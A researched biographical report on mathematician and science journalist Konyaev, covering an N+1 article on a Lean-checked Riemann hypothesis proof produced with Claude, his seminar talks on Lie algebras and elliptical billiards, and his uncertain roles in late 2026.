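On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Diana Rozova explained it for N+1 a week later under the headline "Now a theorem?". She begins with Leonhard Euler's sum of 1737, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which has a finite value only when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and look for the points where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. These other zeros matter because an exact formula links them to the distribution of the prime numbers.

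Rozova turns to the proof only after this. Alpöge published a four-page note outlining the argument, along with more than 17 million lines of code that Claude had written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Rozova compares Lean to a compiler, the program that checks a programmer's code. She also quotes from the note, in which Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

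The editors gave the article a difficulty of 5.1, the same as the one about Stradivari's violins.

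## What does he do as a lecturer and broadcaster, and what is his role now?

### Talks to mathematicians

Konyaev kept giving seminar talks throughout his years in journalism. In April 2010, when he was probably already working at Lenta.ru, he and A. A. Korotkevich gave a joint talk on a generalised argument shift method, the earliest of his talks listed on Math-Net.Ru. In November 2014, four months after starting Obrazovach, he spoke about quantising the same method. Quantisation replaces functions with operators, as in quantum mechanics, and it is difficult to choose operators that still commute. In October 2015, when he was running the six-month-old N+1, he gave a talk on compatible structures of Nijenhuis type.

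Most of his audiences were specialists in geometry or Lie algebras. He spoke most often at "Modern geometry methods", a Wednesday evening seminar. In February 2014 he spoke there about classifying Lie algebras by their orbits, a month after publishing a paper on the subject. An orbit is the set of points that the symmetries can move a given point to. For the rotations of ordinary space, the orbits are two-dimensional spheres around the centre. Konyaev's paper classified the Lie algebras whose typical orbits also have dimension two. Ten years later he presented his work on integrable systems at the Vitushkin seminar, which covers complex analysis in several variables.

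Two of the talks from late 2025, both given with V. A. Kibkalo, were about billiards. In the classical case, a ball bounces without friction on an elliptical table. Apart from a few special paths, every straight segment of the ball's path, extended if necessary, is tangent to the same ellipse or hyperbola, which has the same two foci as the table. This curve acts as a conserved quantity because it stays the same throughout the motion.

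If the table's edge is x²/a + y²/b = 1, the curves with the same foci are x²/(a − λ) + y²/(b − λ) = 1, one for each suitable value of λ. One ellipse and one hyperbola from this family pass through any point off the axes. Their two values of λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (a − x², −xy) and (−xy, b − y²), which is a Nijenhuis operator. In higher dimensions, surfaces called quadrics, such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids, replace the curves. The October talk was about families of quadrics that arise from metrics with shared geodesics.

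Konyaev has spoken much more often since 2018. Math-Net.Ru lists eight talks from 2010 to 2017 and 21 from 2018 to 2025. He had handed over the editorship of N+1 by May 2018, which may have left him more time. His project with Bolsinov and Matveev, which began in 2017, also gave him new results to present. The site may be missing some of his talks, since it lists only nine of his articles, far fewer than the dissertation council counted.

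### Lectures and broadcasts for the public

No dated public lecture, radio programme or television appearance by Konyaev has been found. He reportedly hosts the KuJi Podcast with the comedian Timur Karginov, but no page from the show has been found to confirm this.

An incomplete search also found no dated public statement by Konyaev about AI, including on the mathematical proofs of 2026. N+1 covers AI regularly, but its articles are not evidence of what its founder thinks. For example, Marat Khamadeev's article of 12 November 2026, about a contest in which people used AI agents to recheck papers from a machine-learning conference, carries a notice that the editors may not share the author's opinion.

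### His position in late 2026

Konyaev was still an associate professor at the university shortly before his doctoral defence, according to his Math-Net.Ru entry, which runs to 8 December 2025. No later source shows whether he has since been promoted.

The latest dated evidence that Konyaev held a post at N+1 is from May 2018, when he was its publisher. It is unknown whether he still runs the magazine or owns any of it. There is no dated evidence that he was on air in 2026.
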